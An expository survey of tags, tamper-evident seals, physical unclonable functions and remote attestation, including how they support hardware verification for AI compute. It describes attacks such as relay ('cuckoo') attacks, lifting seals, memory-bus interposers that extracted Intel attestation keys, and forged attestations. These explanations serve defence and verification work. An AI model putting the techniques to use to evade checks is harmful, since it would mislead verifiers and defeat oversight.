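# Physical unclonable functions, tags and tamper-evident seals for binding identity to objects

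## Keys, identities and objects

Physical unclonable functions, tags and tamper-evident seals are physical ways to tie an identity to an object. The identity is an entry in somebody's records, such as a serial number, a cryptographic key or a photograph of a surface. The object might be a chip, a server or a shipping container. People have used tags and seals for at least 7,000 years, according to Johnston and Garcia's *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, and customs services, banks, couriers and nuclear inspectors still rely on them. Physical unclonable functions are newer and come from electronics. They matter because so much identification now happens by cryptography over a network, without anyone looking at the object.

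Every use of these devices involves a verifier, who wants to know which object is present and whether anyone has opened it, and a holder, who has custody of the object and may want to deceive the verifier.

### Signatures, certificates and attestations

A secret key is a long random number that its owner keeps private. In public-key cryptography, each secret key has a matching public key, which the owner can share freely because nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from it. To sign a message, the owner runs a calculation on the message and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check the result, which is called the signature. A valid signature shows that something with access to the secret key processed exactly that message, but not what that something was or where it was.

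A verifier needs evidence that a public key belongs to a particular product. The manufacturer can provide it with a certificate, which is a statement, signed with the manufacturer's own private key, that a certain public key belongs to a device it made. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force document that sets out the standard vocabulary for remote attestation, gives the example of a certificate for a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the device's hardware. The verifier stores the manufacturer's public key in advance and uses it to check the certificate, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the device's signature.

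An attestation is a signed statement by a device about what it is and what it is running. Typically, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The device measures its firmware and configuration, then signs the measurements and the nonce with its attestation key, a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, and compares the measurements with known-good values. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a similar process for Nvidia's data-centre processors, with a device identity fused into the hardware and signed measurements of firmware and configuration. The nonce keeps the holder from replaying an old attestation, but as Birkholz and colleagues point out, it shows only that the signature is recent, and the device may have gathered the measurements long before.

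All of this depends on the attestation key staying in the device named in its certificate. If the factory generates the key outside the device and copies it in, the whole path needs protection. If the device generates its own key, the factory has to be sure that the public key it certifies came from that device and not from an attacker. The device's user may be able to export even a properly certified key, as *I-HITL* (2026) notes, so a careful verifier also checks what the attestation reports about export. Physical extraction, which bypasses the device's export rules, is a separate danger with its own documented cases.

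### Four claims

A person who calls a server "authentic" may be making any of four claims:

- type: it is a genuine product of a certain make and model;
- individual: it is the same one that the verifier examined before;
- unopened: nobody has opened it since that examination;
- place: it is in a certain place, which can mean a country, a building or the box on the table.

A manufacturer's certificate is good support for the type claim, but people often treat it as evidence of more than that. Birkholz and colleagues use the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. The company wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of the right make. For that it needs something specific to each machine, such as a list of individual public keys.

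Some attestations cannot identify an individual device even in principle. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) reports that the default signing key on Android phones may be a factory key shared by many devices, so the certificate does not identify the phone. Intel's SGX, a protected mode of its processors, has used group signatures, which let anyone check that some member of a large group signed without learning which one. Designers choose such schemes to stop websites and services from tracking people by their hardware, but the schemes also prevent verifiers from counting individual machines.

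The place claim is hard to verify even at a distance of one metre. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, observe that a verifier can easily confirm that some genuine security chip performed a task, but cannot easily confirm that the chip was inside a particular device. In their example, the host of a confidential meeting asks each guest's phone for a signed log showing that its microphone stayed off. A dishonest guest leaves the microphone on and supplies a genuine log from an accomplice's phone elsewhere, and the host cannot tell the difference. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) recounts a proposal to split the check into "existence checking", which ordinary attestation handles, and "residence checking", which establishes that the attesting hardware is in the specific device. At the scale of cities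 and countries, *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network,Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) concludes that neither attestation nor a physical unclonable function can prove location by itself.

The claim that a device has not been opened is independent of all the other claims. A server can be genuine, the same one as last year and in its proper rack, and still have a probe that someone soldered to its circuit board last week, because firmware measurements do not cover added wiring.

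### What each physical device supports

A tag is a mark, added or intrinsic, that identifies one individual object, such as a car's number plate. In *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, Johnston and Warner (2010) distinguish inventory tags, which are for settings with no adversary, from security tags, which must resist both counterfeiting and removal to another object. Most serial-number stickers are inventory tags, even when people use them for security. Random-pattern tags are harder to counterfeit. Their detail comes from a process that nobody controls, such as particles settling in a resin, so even the maker would struggle to duplicate one.

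A seal supports the claim that an object has not been opened. It records an opening but does not necessarily make opening hard. A lock delays entry and a burglar alarm reports it at once, but a seal provides no information until somebody inspects it. Johnston and Garcia define defeating a seal as opening it and closing it again, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. Tearing a seal off does not defeat it, because the inspector will see that it is missing. They also explain why tags and seals are so often combined. A seal without an identity of its own is worthless, because the holder can break it and fit another. A security tag that shows no sign of removal is little better, because the holder can move it to another object.

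A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a physical structure whose random manufacturing variation gives repeatable measurements that are meant to be infeasible to reproduce in another object. The verifier applies a stimulus (the challenge) and compares the resulting measurement (the response) with one taken at enrolment, the first trusted measurement of the object. A PUF supports the individual claim for whatever object physically contains it. Many chips also use a PUF internally to produce a secret key, so the key need not be stored in memory while the power is off.

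An enclosure surrounds the object, so it can support the claim that the object is unopened over a whole surface, while a seal covers only one joint. Weingart, in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, sorts enclosures by how they deal with an intruder. A tamper-resistant enclosure slows the intruder down, as a bank vault does. A tamper-evident one leaves a trace of interference that a later inspection can find, such as white paint that bleeds red when scratched. A tamper-responsive one detects the interference as it happens and acts, typically by erasing keys. Smith (2011) remarks in *Tamper Evidence* that "tamper-proof" is a marketing term and that engineers regard it as an aspiration.

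The choice between tamper evidence and tamper response depends on what the verifier can do afterwards. Tamper evidence works only if someone inspects the object, as Weingart stresses. Tamper response works without an inspector, but its sensors need constant power, usually from a battery, and a false alarm can destroy a working machine. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply the distinction to the processors that train AI models. They argue that tamper evidence is enough for verifying what the processors have done, because tampering with a large number of them would be discovered. If the owner has promised something about future use, the enclosure must be able to disable the processor before anyone can remove the controls.

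Some enclosures act as both a PUF and a seal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a design in which the device derives a key from measurements of its enclosure. Damage to the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key, even if the damage happened while the power was off. Such an enclosure supports both the claim that this is a particular device and the claim that it has not been opened.

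None of these devices can by itself support a claim about where an object is. The verifier also needs a person on the spot or a way to measure distance, such as timing how quickly a reply comes back.

### How the binding fails

Copying means making a second object that passes for the first. A copy of a secret key is identical to the original because the key is a number, whereas a copy of a tag or seal only has to pass the inspection it will undergo. Johnston and Warner warn that counterfeiters usually need to imitate only the superficial appearance of a security device, and perhaps its apparent performance, which is much easier than reproducing the device.

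In a transfer, the holder moves a genuine tag, label or seal from its original object to another, so only the pairing is false. Specialists in seals call this lifting. Even the best random pattern gives no protection against it if the pattern peels off in one piece.

Emulation means producing the correct response from a model or a recording, without the original object. A tag with one fixed appearance is vulnerable when the verifier sees only the reader's output, because a single recording contains everything the verifier will ever ask for. A PUF with very many possible challenges resists recordings, but an attacker may still be able to use a model to predict responses they have never seen.

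In a relay attack, the holder passes the verifier's challenge to the genuine object somewhere else and returns its answer, so the attack needs neither a copy nor a model of the object. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues trace how relay survives the obvious remedies. Even if the verifier connects a cable directly to the device to shut out other machines nearby, malicious software on the device can forward the challenge over a second channel to an accomplice device, whose uncompromised security chip signs it. That chip cannot detect that its answer will be used for fraud. This is usually called a cuckoo attack. *simTPM* (2019) sets out one remedy, in which the verifier knows beforehand the public key of the chip in the intended machine, which amounts to enrolment. This prevents an attacker from substituting a different chip, but it doesn't reveal whether the correct chip is in the wrong place.

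Similar attacks are possible in data centres. The main threat in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is an operator who forwards attestation requests to an honest machine elsewhere to mislead the verifier about where a workload runs. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), the attacker combines a genuine attestation from a machine they can physically reach with a genuine certificate from an organisation whose machines they cannot reach. Both documents are valid, but the verifier fails to notice that they belong to different computers.

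An intruder can also bypass the seal. A seal on a lid shows only whether the lid was opened, and a container can also be entered through its other sides, hinges, vents or cable holes. Servers are hard to seal fully because they have to let heat out.

Finally, the holder may corrupt the reader or the enrolment record instead of attacking the object's protections. A reader that always shows a match makes every tag appear valid, and a false entry in the record makes a working reader give the wrong result. Johnston and Warner list tampering with seal data, tampering with readers and planting insiders among more than 105 general methods of attack on seals. They also argue that a seal is no better than its "use protocol", which covers everything from purchase and storage to training inspectors and disposing of old seals.

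### A server with four protections

A server might have an attestation key inside its main chip, a serial-number sticker on the outside, a random-pattern tag bonded to the metal of the chassis, and a numbered seal across the edge of the lid. At enrolment, the verifier stores the public key, the serial number, an image of the tag and the seal's number in a single record. Later, the verifier checks all four. The table gives the result of each check after four events, assuming that nobody has counterfeited the tag or the seal.

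| Event | Key in the chip | Serial sticker | Random-pattern tag | Seal on the lid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip moved to another server | Only if the verifier can rule out relay | No | No | Yes, if the chip left through the lid |
| Key extracted, chip left in place | No | No | No | Only if the extraction required opening the lid |
| Sticker moved to another machine | Yes, if that machine has to sign and cannot relay | No | Yes | Yes, if the inspector compares its number |
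| Lid opened and closed | No | No | No | Yes |

If someone moves the chip out of its chassis, its signatures remain valid because the key moves with it. A verifier working over the network sees nothing wrong. A verifier standing beside the old chassis finds the right sticker and the right tag, but can detect the loss by requesting a signature from that chassis, unless the holder can relay the request to the chip. Extracting the key is worse, because the original chip stays in the chassis and can still sign there while a copy of the key is used elsewhere. If the attacker extracted the key through software, the seal is also intact.

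In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges over servers that prosecutors say were secretly sent to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Officials allege that the accused moved labels and serial numbers from real servers to dummy machines, StratNews Global reported. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, the indictment describes a recording from 18 December 2025 of people swapping serial-number stickers on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. Months earlier the manufacturer's compliance team had recorded 2,107 servers, and prosecutors say the machines on show were non-working dummies. One defendant pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026; another has pleaded not guilty. A random-pattern tag on each genuine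 chassis, with a record to compare it against, would have exposed the dummies. A request for a signature would also have exposed them, because a machine that does not run cannot sign, although the holder could have tried to relay the request to the real server abroad.

Only the seal shows that the lid has been opened, and only to an inspector who examines it. The verifier could instead replace the lid and seal with an enclosure from which the chip derives its key. Opening the enclosure would destroy the key, so the next request for a signature would fail even with no inspector on site. Petrie and Aarne point out two limits. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to catch some attacks unless faster sensors back it up. The rebuilt key also passes through ordinary wires and registers, where a probe that had got inside the enclosure could read it.

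## Why a valid attestation does not show that a chip is present

Suppose a holder claims that a certain processor is at work in a certain building, and the verifier receives a valid attestation over the network. To conclude that the processor is really there, the verifier has to accept four premises:

1. The signature verifies, and the manufacturer has certified the key behind it.
2. Only the certified chip holds that key.
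3. That chip did the work in question.
4. That chip is where the holder says it is.

The verifier can check the signature and the certificate by calculation. The other premises concern physical objects, and any of them can be false while the signature stays valid. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes a 2025 demonstration in which researchers forged an Intel attestation full of nonsensical measurements and Intel's verification procedure still gave it the highest rating, "UpToDate".

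### Keys taken from up-to-date servers

The researchers could forge the attestation because they had stolen a genuine key. They attacked a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that hides programs and data even from whoever controls the operating system. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud providers rent out. The processor encrypts whatever a TEE keeps in the server's memory modules because an intruder can reach the wiring between the modules and the processor.

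On Intel servers, the secrets that pass through this memory include attestation keys. An Intel-signed program running under SGX holds a key that Intel has certified for the individual processor. The program uses this key to certify the keys that sign attestations. Anyone who obtains the certified key can certify their own signing keys and then attest to anything.

The weakness is that server processors encrypt memory deterministically, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail*. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who records the memory traffic can learn from the repetitions. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this flaw, but Intel changed the design to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

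An attacker reaches the traffic by installing an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack of this type, WireTap, on 30 September 2025. They built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The attack worked against SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory, and extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes. The key came from "a machine in fully trusted status", according to a statement from the researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025). They used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential transactions, and received the secret seed that its members share.

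Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed at about the same time, also targets DDR4 servers. Its interposer tampers with memory addresses instead of only observing memory traffic. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, puts the cost of the two projects' interposers at $50 to $1,000.

The TEE.fail attack followed on 28 October 2025. The Georgia Tech and Purdue team, working with Stephan van Schaik, extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had priced a comparable set-up at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Intel-certified key from a machine that still had "UpToDate" status. According to the Ritual essay, the extraction took about 15 minutes.

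Against AMD, the team recovered only signing keys belonging to ordinary software inside a protected virtual machine, on a Zen 5 server with AMD's newest defence switched on. This breaks the virtual machine's confidentiality but does not expose AMD's attestation key. *TEE Anchor* distinguishes designs by where they keep the attestation key, because an attacker with an interposer can extract it from systems that hold it in main memory, such as SGX and TDX.

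Stealing a chip's key does not change the chip's "UpToDate" rating, because the rating depends on the version of its security components and not on what has happened to its key. Intel can revoke the certificate only after someone discovers the theft. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption with a microcode update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

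### A genuine report from another computer's GPU

In an AI server, the main processor runs the virtual machine while graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs sign their own attestations. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the entries in the verified result, and all of them can be correct for a GPU that had no part in the work.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX. They used their stolen Intel key to forge the virtual machine's attestation and presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and both passed. The Nvidia attestation was genuine, but nothing bound it to the virtual machine that was supposedly using the GPU. The researchers then ran a notebook server and a language model chat interface without any TEE protection.

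Normally the software inside the virtual machine requests the report from its own GPU, so the pairing is only as reliable as that software. The experiment replaced the software and forged the evidence for it, so it does not show how easily a holder could borrow a GPU report without first stealing an Intel key.

Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have since been working on joint attestation. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, define a combined result for virtual machines and Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It has a field for whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", but the field is optional and can be set to "unknown". They assume that nobody attaches another GPU after the check and that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, which large training runs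 rely on. Intel (2026) already offers a service that checks a virtual machine and Nvidia H100 or B200 GPUs in one workflow. The protection a joint check gives against a stolen Intel key depends on where the evidence of the pairing comes from. If it comes only from the virtual machine's report, the thief can forge it along with the rest of the report.

### The cuckoo attack

A cuckoo attack passes off another machine's security chip as the local one. Parno named it in 2008 in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The paper discusses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an inexpensive security chip in many ordinary computers. In its example, malware on a user's computer relays her questions to a TPM in the attacker's possession, so she trusts the infected computer and types in her secrets.

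Parno set the problem out in predicate logic, and the proof is short:

- Alice trusts herself to judge that her computer is physically secure.
- Her computer, which has malware on it, reports that it contains a TPM called M. One axiom of the model is that a computer contains whichever TPM it reports.
- A TPM in a physically secure computer is trustworthy, and a computer with a trustworthy TPM is trustworthy too. So Alice should trust her computer.
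- But M is really in the attacker's machine, which is not physically secure. So M is untrustworthy, and so is any computer that contains it.

The axioms therefore imply that Alice's computer is both trusted and untrusted. Parno traces the contradiction to the axiom that accepts what the computer reports about which TPM it contains, and he proposes two kinds of replacement. The first is a direct hardware connection, such as a special port that lets the user's own device communicate with the TPM without going through the computer's software. He considers this the strongest remedy but doubts that manufacturers would adopt it. The second is to rely on a trusted person to say which key belongs in which machine. A manufacturer could print a fingerprint of the key on the case, although in a public place an attacker could cover or replace the label. A third party could issue a certificate linking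 the TPM to the machine, but Parno objects that the third party would face the same problem of finding out which TPM is inside.

His user at least has the computer in front of her and can vouch for its physical security, since the threat is malware. A verifier checking somebody else's data centre has less assurance of physical security, because the holder may be the attacker and controls both the building and the software.

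### Why relay needs no stolen key

A signature depends on the message and the key, so it does not show where the chip is. A relayed answer is fresh, so checking the nonce does not reveal the relay. A holder with one genuine chip and a network connection can therefore relay valid answers without an interposer, even if the chip protects its key perfectly.

Because no signal travels faster than light, a verifier could in principle limit how far away a chip might be by timing its response. Parno found this impractical for TPMs, which took half a second or more to identify themselves, with considerable variation between brands and even on a single chip. Newer systems are still slow: *TEE Anchor* cites about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a physical TPM and 300 for one from a virtual TPM. The verifier could subtract a constant delay, but variation is harder to deal with. Light travels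 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so if a chip's normal response time varies by that much, the margin is enough for a round trip to a chip 1,500 kilometres away.

Disconnecting the machine from every network would stop relay, but it would not stop a holder who has already extracted a key from another chip and copied it onto the machine. Parno pointed this out in 2008, and WireTap and TEE.fail have since shown that extraction can be cheap on Intel servers. A verifier has to rule out both relay and copying, and a defence against one may not stop the other.

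Encrypting the connection does not show that a chip is present either. Some protocols tie an attestation to an encrypted session to assure the verifier that the session ends inside a TEE. *TEE Anchor* describes two attacks that Sardar and colleagues published against such protocols in 2026. One diverts the connection to a different machine running identical software. In the other, the attacker takes data from a session with the genuine machine and reuses it in their own session with the verifier.

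Sometimes a holder does not need to relay. Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines use, and the Ritual essay points out that anyone can run it on a TDX machine in a basement. The attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data centre, because the machine is genuine, the firmware is Google's and the attestation contains nothing about where the machine is.

### Who is responsible for physical access

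Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but do not regard them as failures of their products. Intel says TEE.fail does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. AMD gives the same reply in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to researchers who reported the class of weakness that Battering RAM exploits.

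According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released firmware in December 2025 against an attack that requires physical access, although it maintained that the attack was outside its threat model. AMD also fixes flaws that an administrator could exploit without touching the hardware, such as the memory-routing error described in its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. The interposer attacks are harder to fix because the weakness is in the encryption hardware.

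The manufacturers assume that whoever has custody of the server will keep attackers away from it. That is reasonable for a bank renting machines from a large cloud provider, but not for a blockchain that lets any stranger with a valid attestation join. WireTap advises such networks to require permission as well as a valid attestation. According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response either already restricted membership or began to do so.

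*Proof of Cloud* makes the reliance on custody explicit by treating the data-centre operator as a disinterested third party. It argues that a cloud company that attacked its customers' hardware would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This holds only if the operator has no large stake in the deception. A company checking its supplier's cloud provider can often assume that, but a government checking whether a rival state's data centres keep to an agreement cannot, because the operator may be the holder or may have to obey the holder.

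### Registers that tie chips to facilities

Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 let a verifier check which operator has vouched for a machine. Most use a number that identifies an individual processor and already appears in its attestation or certificate. The operator signs or publishes a statement that the number belongs to one of its machines, and the verifier looks for a match. The operator therefore acts as Parno's trusted third party for its whole fleet.

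Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a specific platform belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). *TEE Anchor*, from September 2026, reports that Intel now ships it with its standard attestation software. Google's approach is simpler. Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, describes a public Google registry in which a verifier can look up the number from a TDX attestation and learn whether the machine is Google's. This largely addresses the problem in the basement example. AMD lets registered cloud providers replace a chip's usual attestation key with one that identifies the provider.

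*TEE Anchor* proposes that any organisation issue such certificates for its own Intel, AMD or Arm processors. The organisation can then revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip's manufacturer. In tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. *Proof of Cloud* instead links the virtual machine's attestation to a signed report from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, by comparing the boot measurements in both. This gives more evidence about the host machine, but the verifier must also trust the TPM. AMD's current attestations also lack some measurements that this comparison needs.

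The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate group, wants to avoid relying on any single operator. Its members verify where individual machines are, including by visiting them, and decide by majority vote what to add to a shared register. According to the Ritual essay, only the human-witness stage was in operation, and inspecting processors one at a time was unlikely to scale.

Registers make a stolen Intel key less useful. Intel's certificate ties the key to the identifying number of the processor it came from, so a thief who extracts a key from a server at home can forge attestations only for that server, which is not on the register. The protection fails if the thief copied the key from a registered processor before it reached the data centre, because the register entry would be correct while the copy was in use elsewhere. *TEE Anchor* excludes supply-chain attacks from its threat model and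 suggests that organisations reset a machine's identity data when they install it.

A register entry can also go out of date. If the owner moves a listed server to another country, its entry still matches until somebody revokes it, and an owner who wants to hide the move will not revoke it. Outside witnesses can establish where the server was on the day they visited, but they need tags or seals to find out later whether anyone has moved or opened it.

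These schemes identify main processors, or in *Proof of Cloud* the TPM in the same machine, but with AI hardware the verifier may care most about the GPUs. The entry helps to verify a GPU only if something binds that GPU to the listed machine, and that binding was missing when Chuang and colleagues borrowed their Nvidia attestation.

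## What a physical unclonable function is and how it yields a key

A chip needs the same attestation key each time it is switched on. Chips usually store the key in non-volatile memory, which holds its contents without power. *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2015) notes that such memory tends to be vulnerable to physical attack because its contents are permanent, and that protective coatings and sensors are expensive. A chip with a PUF instead measures small irregularities in its own circuits at startup and calculates the key from them.

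### What counts as a PUF

A PUF has to meet four conditions:

- repeatable: one object gives nearly the same response each time it receives the same challenge;
- distinct: different objects of the same design give very different responses to that challenge;
- unpredictable: someone who has seen other responses, from this object or its siblings, cannot work out the next one;
- infeasible to reproduce: nobody can make a second object with the same responses, including the maker of the first.

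The last condition is unusual, and Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002) call it manufacturer resistance in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*. They argue that a chip factory cannot control the tiny variations in its own process, so a counterfeiter with the complete design would still need to produce a huge number of chips and measure each one to find a match. A verifier can therefore trust the manufacturer less, but must still trust it to some extent, because a manufacturer that cannot copy a chip can still record its responses before shipping it.

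An attacker with a recording or a model can deceive a verifier who sees only the responses. Researchers therefore distinguish physical unclonability (nobody can build a physical copy) from mathematical unclonability (nobody can write a program that predicts the responses). *Secret Key Agreement with Physical Unclonable Functions* (2020) requires a PUF to have both properties. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) also rules out both physical and software clones. Most engineers use the name more loosely, even for circuits that attackers have learned to model.

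PUFs have also been hard to define formally. Gassend and colleagues required that an attacker who no longer has the device should know almost nothing about its response to a random challenge, even after making a number of measurements polynomial in the device's size. *A formal definition and a new security mechanism of physical unclonable functions* (2012) recounts an objection from Rührmair and colleagues that no object can satisfy this definition, because a finite object contains only a polynomial amount of information. They proposed asking instead whether prediction is hard with current technology. Under that definition, a device can stop being a PUF when measuring equipment improves, which matters to a verifier who wants to rely on it for decades.

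### The optical PUF

Ravikanth Pappu and colleagues at MIT described one of the first PUFs in 2002, under the name "physical one-way function". The object was a tile of clear epoxy, 10 by 10 by 2.5 millimetres, filled with tiny glass spheres. The materials cost about one cent. A measurement has four steps:

1. The reader shines a laser into the tile at a chosen position and angle, which are the challenge.
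2. The spheres scatter the light many times, and the scattered waves interfere with each other.
3. A camera records the resulting speckle, a pattern of bright and dark spots.
4. Software filters the image and reduces it to 2,400 bits, which are the response.

The researchers took 576 responses from four tiles. Responses from different tiles or different angles differed in half their bits on average. When the researchers handled a tile and measured it again under the same conditions, about a quarter of the bits changed. They accepted a tile if no more than 41% of its bits had changed, which gave a false rejection rate of about 1% for a single reading. Drilling a hole half a millimetre wide into a tile changed 46% of the bits, which exceeded this limit.

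Copying a tile would mean placing the spheres with sub-micrometre accuracy throughout its volume. Herder, Yu and colleagues point out in *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications* that the tile is separate from the electronics that read it, so a holder can move it from one processor to another without copying it. They conclude that the PUF and its measuring circuit should be part of the chip that the PUF identifies.

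### Arbiter and ring-oscillator circuits

Gassend and colleagues implemented the idea in silicon using signal delays. Electrical signals take slightly different times to pass through nominally identical wires and gates, and the differences vary from chip to chip.

The arbiter PUF compares these delays by racing two signals. A signal enters two paths of equal designed length at the same moment. The paths run through a series of switches. Each bit of the challenge sets one switch, which either keeps the two signals on their paths or swaps them. At the end, a small circuit called an arbiter outputs 1 if the signal on one path arrives first and 0 if the other does. With 128 switches there are 2¹²⁸ possible challenges, each giving one bit. A chip can produce a longer response by running many copies of the circuit side by side or by repeating the race with different challenges. The basic arbiter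 PUF turned out to be easy to model because the delays of its switch stages add up.

A ring oscillator is a loop of gates in which a signal circulates and keeps reversing. Its frequency depends on the delay around the loop, and the chip measures that frequency by counting the reversals over a fixed time. Gassend and colleagues tested these loops on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. They put the same circuit in the same place on each chip, so any remaining difference came from manufacturing.

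Warming the chips from 25 to 50 °C changed the loops' raw frequencies by 50,000 parts per million, enough to prevent identification. The researchers then divided the frequency of one loop by that of another on the same chip. Heat affects both loops in much the same way, so the ratio changed by only 100 parts per million, while ratios differed between chips by 5,000 to 30,000 parts per million. From this they estimated that ten loops could distinguish ten billion chips.

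Later designs compare oscillators in pairs, and each pair gives one bit that records which oscillator is faster. The bits are not all independent, because if A is faster than B and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C. Herder and colleagues therefore put the limit for N oscillators at log₂(N!) bits, the information in a complete ranking. Sixteen oscillators form 120 pairs but give at most 44 bits.

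### Start-up values of memory

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast working memory inside most processors. Each cell has two halves that hold each other in place, and it can settle as a 0 or a 1. When the power comes on, before anything is written to the cell, the slightly stronger half determines the value. Most cells settle to the same value every time, but that value varies randomly from chip to chip. The challenge is switching the memory on, and the response is the pattern of 0s and 1s.

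In one early test that Herder and colleagues review, about 4% of cells were so evenly balanced that they settled at random. Cells also change with use, so that one holding a 0 for around ten days becomes more likely to start as a 1. SRAM is attractive because manufacturers already put it in their chips. Holcomb and colleagues read start-up patterns from ordinary commercial parts using software alone. The cells in these parts favoured 1 over 0, so 512 bytes, or 4,096 cells, held only about 200 bits of unpredictability.

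### Weak and strong PUFs

Engineers call a PUF "weak" if it has few challenges and "strong" if it has so many that nobody could record all the responses in a reasonable time. The terms describe the number of challenges, not the level of security. SRAM and ring-oscillator PUFs are weak, while optical and arbiter PUFs are strong.

The response of a weak PUF must stay secret, because anyone who learns the single response of an SRAM PUF has a complete mathematical clone of it. Designers therefore use the response to make a key inside the chip, and the chip outputs only the results of using that key.

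A strong PUF can identify its object directly. During enrolment, the verifier sends it many random challenges and stores them with the responses in a secret table. To check the object later, the verifier sends a challenge from the table, compares the response with the stored one and crosses out the entry, since an eavesdropper could replay the response. When the entries run out, the verifier has to enrol the object again.

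Li and Zhuang (2025) argue in *Rethinking PUF Design for Scalable Edge AI* that these tables become unmanageable with millions of devices. The verifier can instead store a mathematical model of each PUF, but a design that is hard for an attacker to model may also be hard for the verifier to model. The stored model must also stay secret, because a thief could use it to answer in the device's place.

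### Telling chips apart with 256 bits

A verifier who compares responses has to allow for noise. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, cite error rates of about 1% to 5% between readings of the same PUF. Take a 256-bit response at the upper end of that range. Two readings of the same chip then differ in about 13 bits on average, and readings of two different chips differ in about 128. Suppose the verifier accepts a chip if at most 25% of the bits, or 64, differ from the enrolled response. If every bit is independent, the binomial distribution gives both error rates:

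- false reject (the right chip differs in 65 bits or more): about 1 in 10²⁷;
- false accept (a wrong chip differs in 64 bits or fewer): about 2.4 in 10¹⁶, or one in four quadrillion.

Identification can tolerate much more noise. Herder and colleagues show measurements of an arbiter PUF in which about 10% of the bits changed between readings. At that rate, the chance of a false reject is still about 1.5 in a trillion. A million chips form roughly 500 billion pairs, and the chance that at least one pair is close enough to confuse is about 1 in 8,000.

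The assumption that the bits are independent is less safe. Lyu and colleagues warn that a nominal 10-bit PUF may provide only about 8 bits of real variety, and the 2,400 bits from Pappu's tiles varied about as much as 233 independent bits would. If the 256 bits here varied only as much as 128 independent ones, the false accept rate would rise to about 6 in a billion, and a million chips would contain about 3,000 confusable pairs. A verifier therefore needs measurements from many chips as well as a count of bits. Maes (2012), in *Physically Unclonable Functions*, used such measurements to compare six types of PUF on 192 test chips, including at extreme temperatures and voltages.

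These error rates cover accidental confusion only. They say nothing about a holder who emulates the right chip or relays the challenge to it.

### From a noisy response to an exact key

A cryptographic key must be reproduced exactly, because a key with one wrong bit is a different key. At a 5% bit error rate, a chip would read all 128 bits correctly only about once in 700 attempts.

The remedy is a fuzzy extractor, which Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) developed in *Fuzzy Extractors* for fingerprints, iris scans and other noisy data. Its first procedure takes an initial reading and produces a secret key and some public information, called helper data. Its second procedure takes a later reading and the helper data and produces exactly the same key, provided the two readings are close enough. The key must remain almost perfectly random to anyone who knows the helper data.

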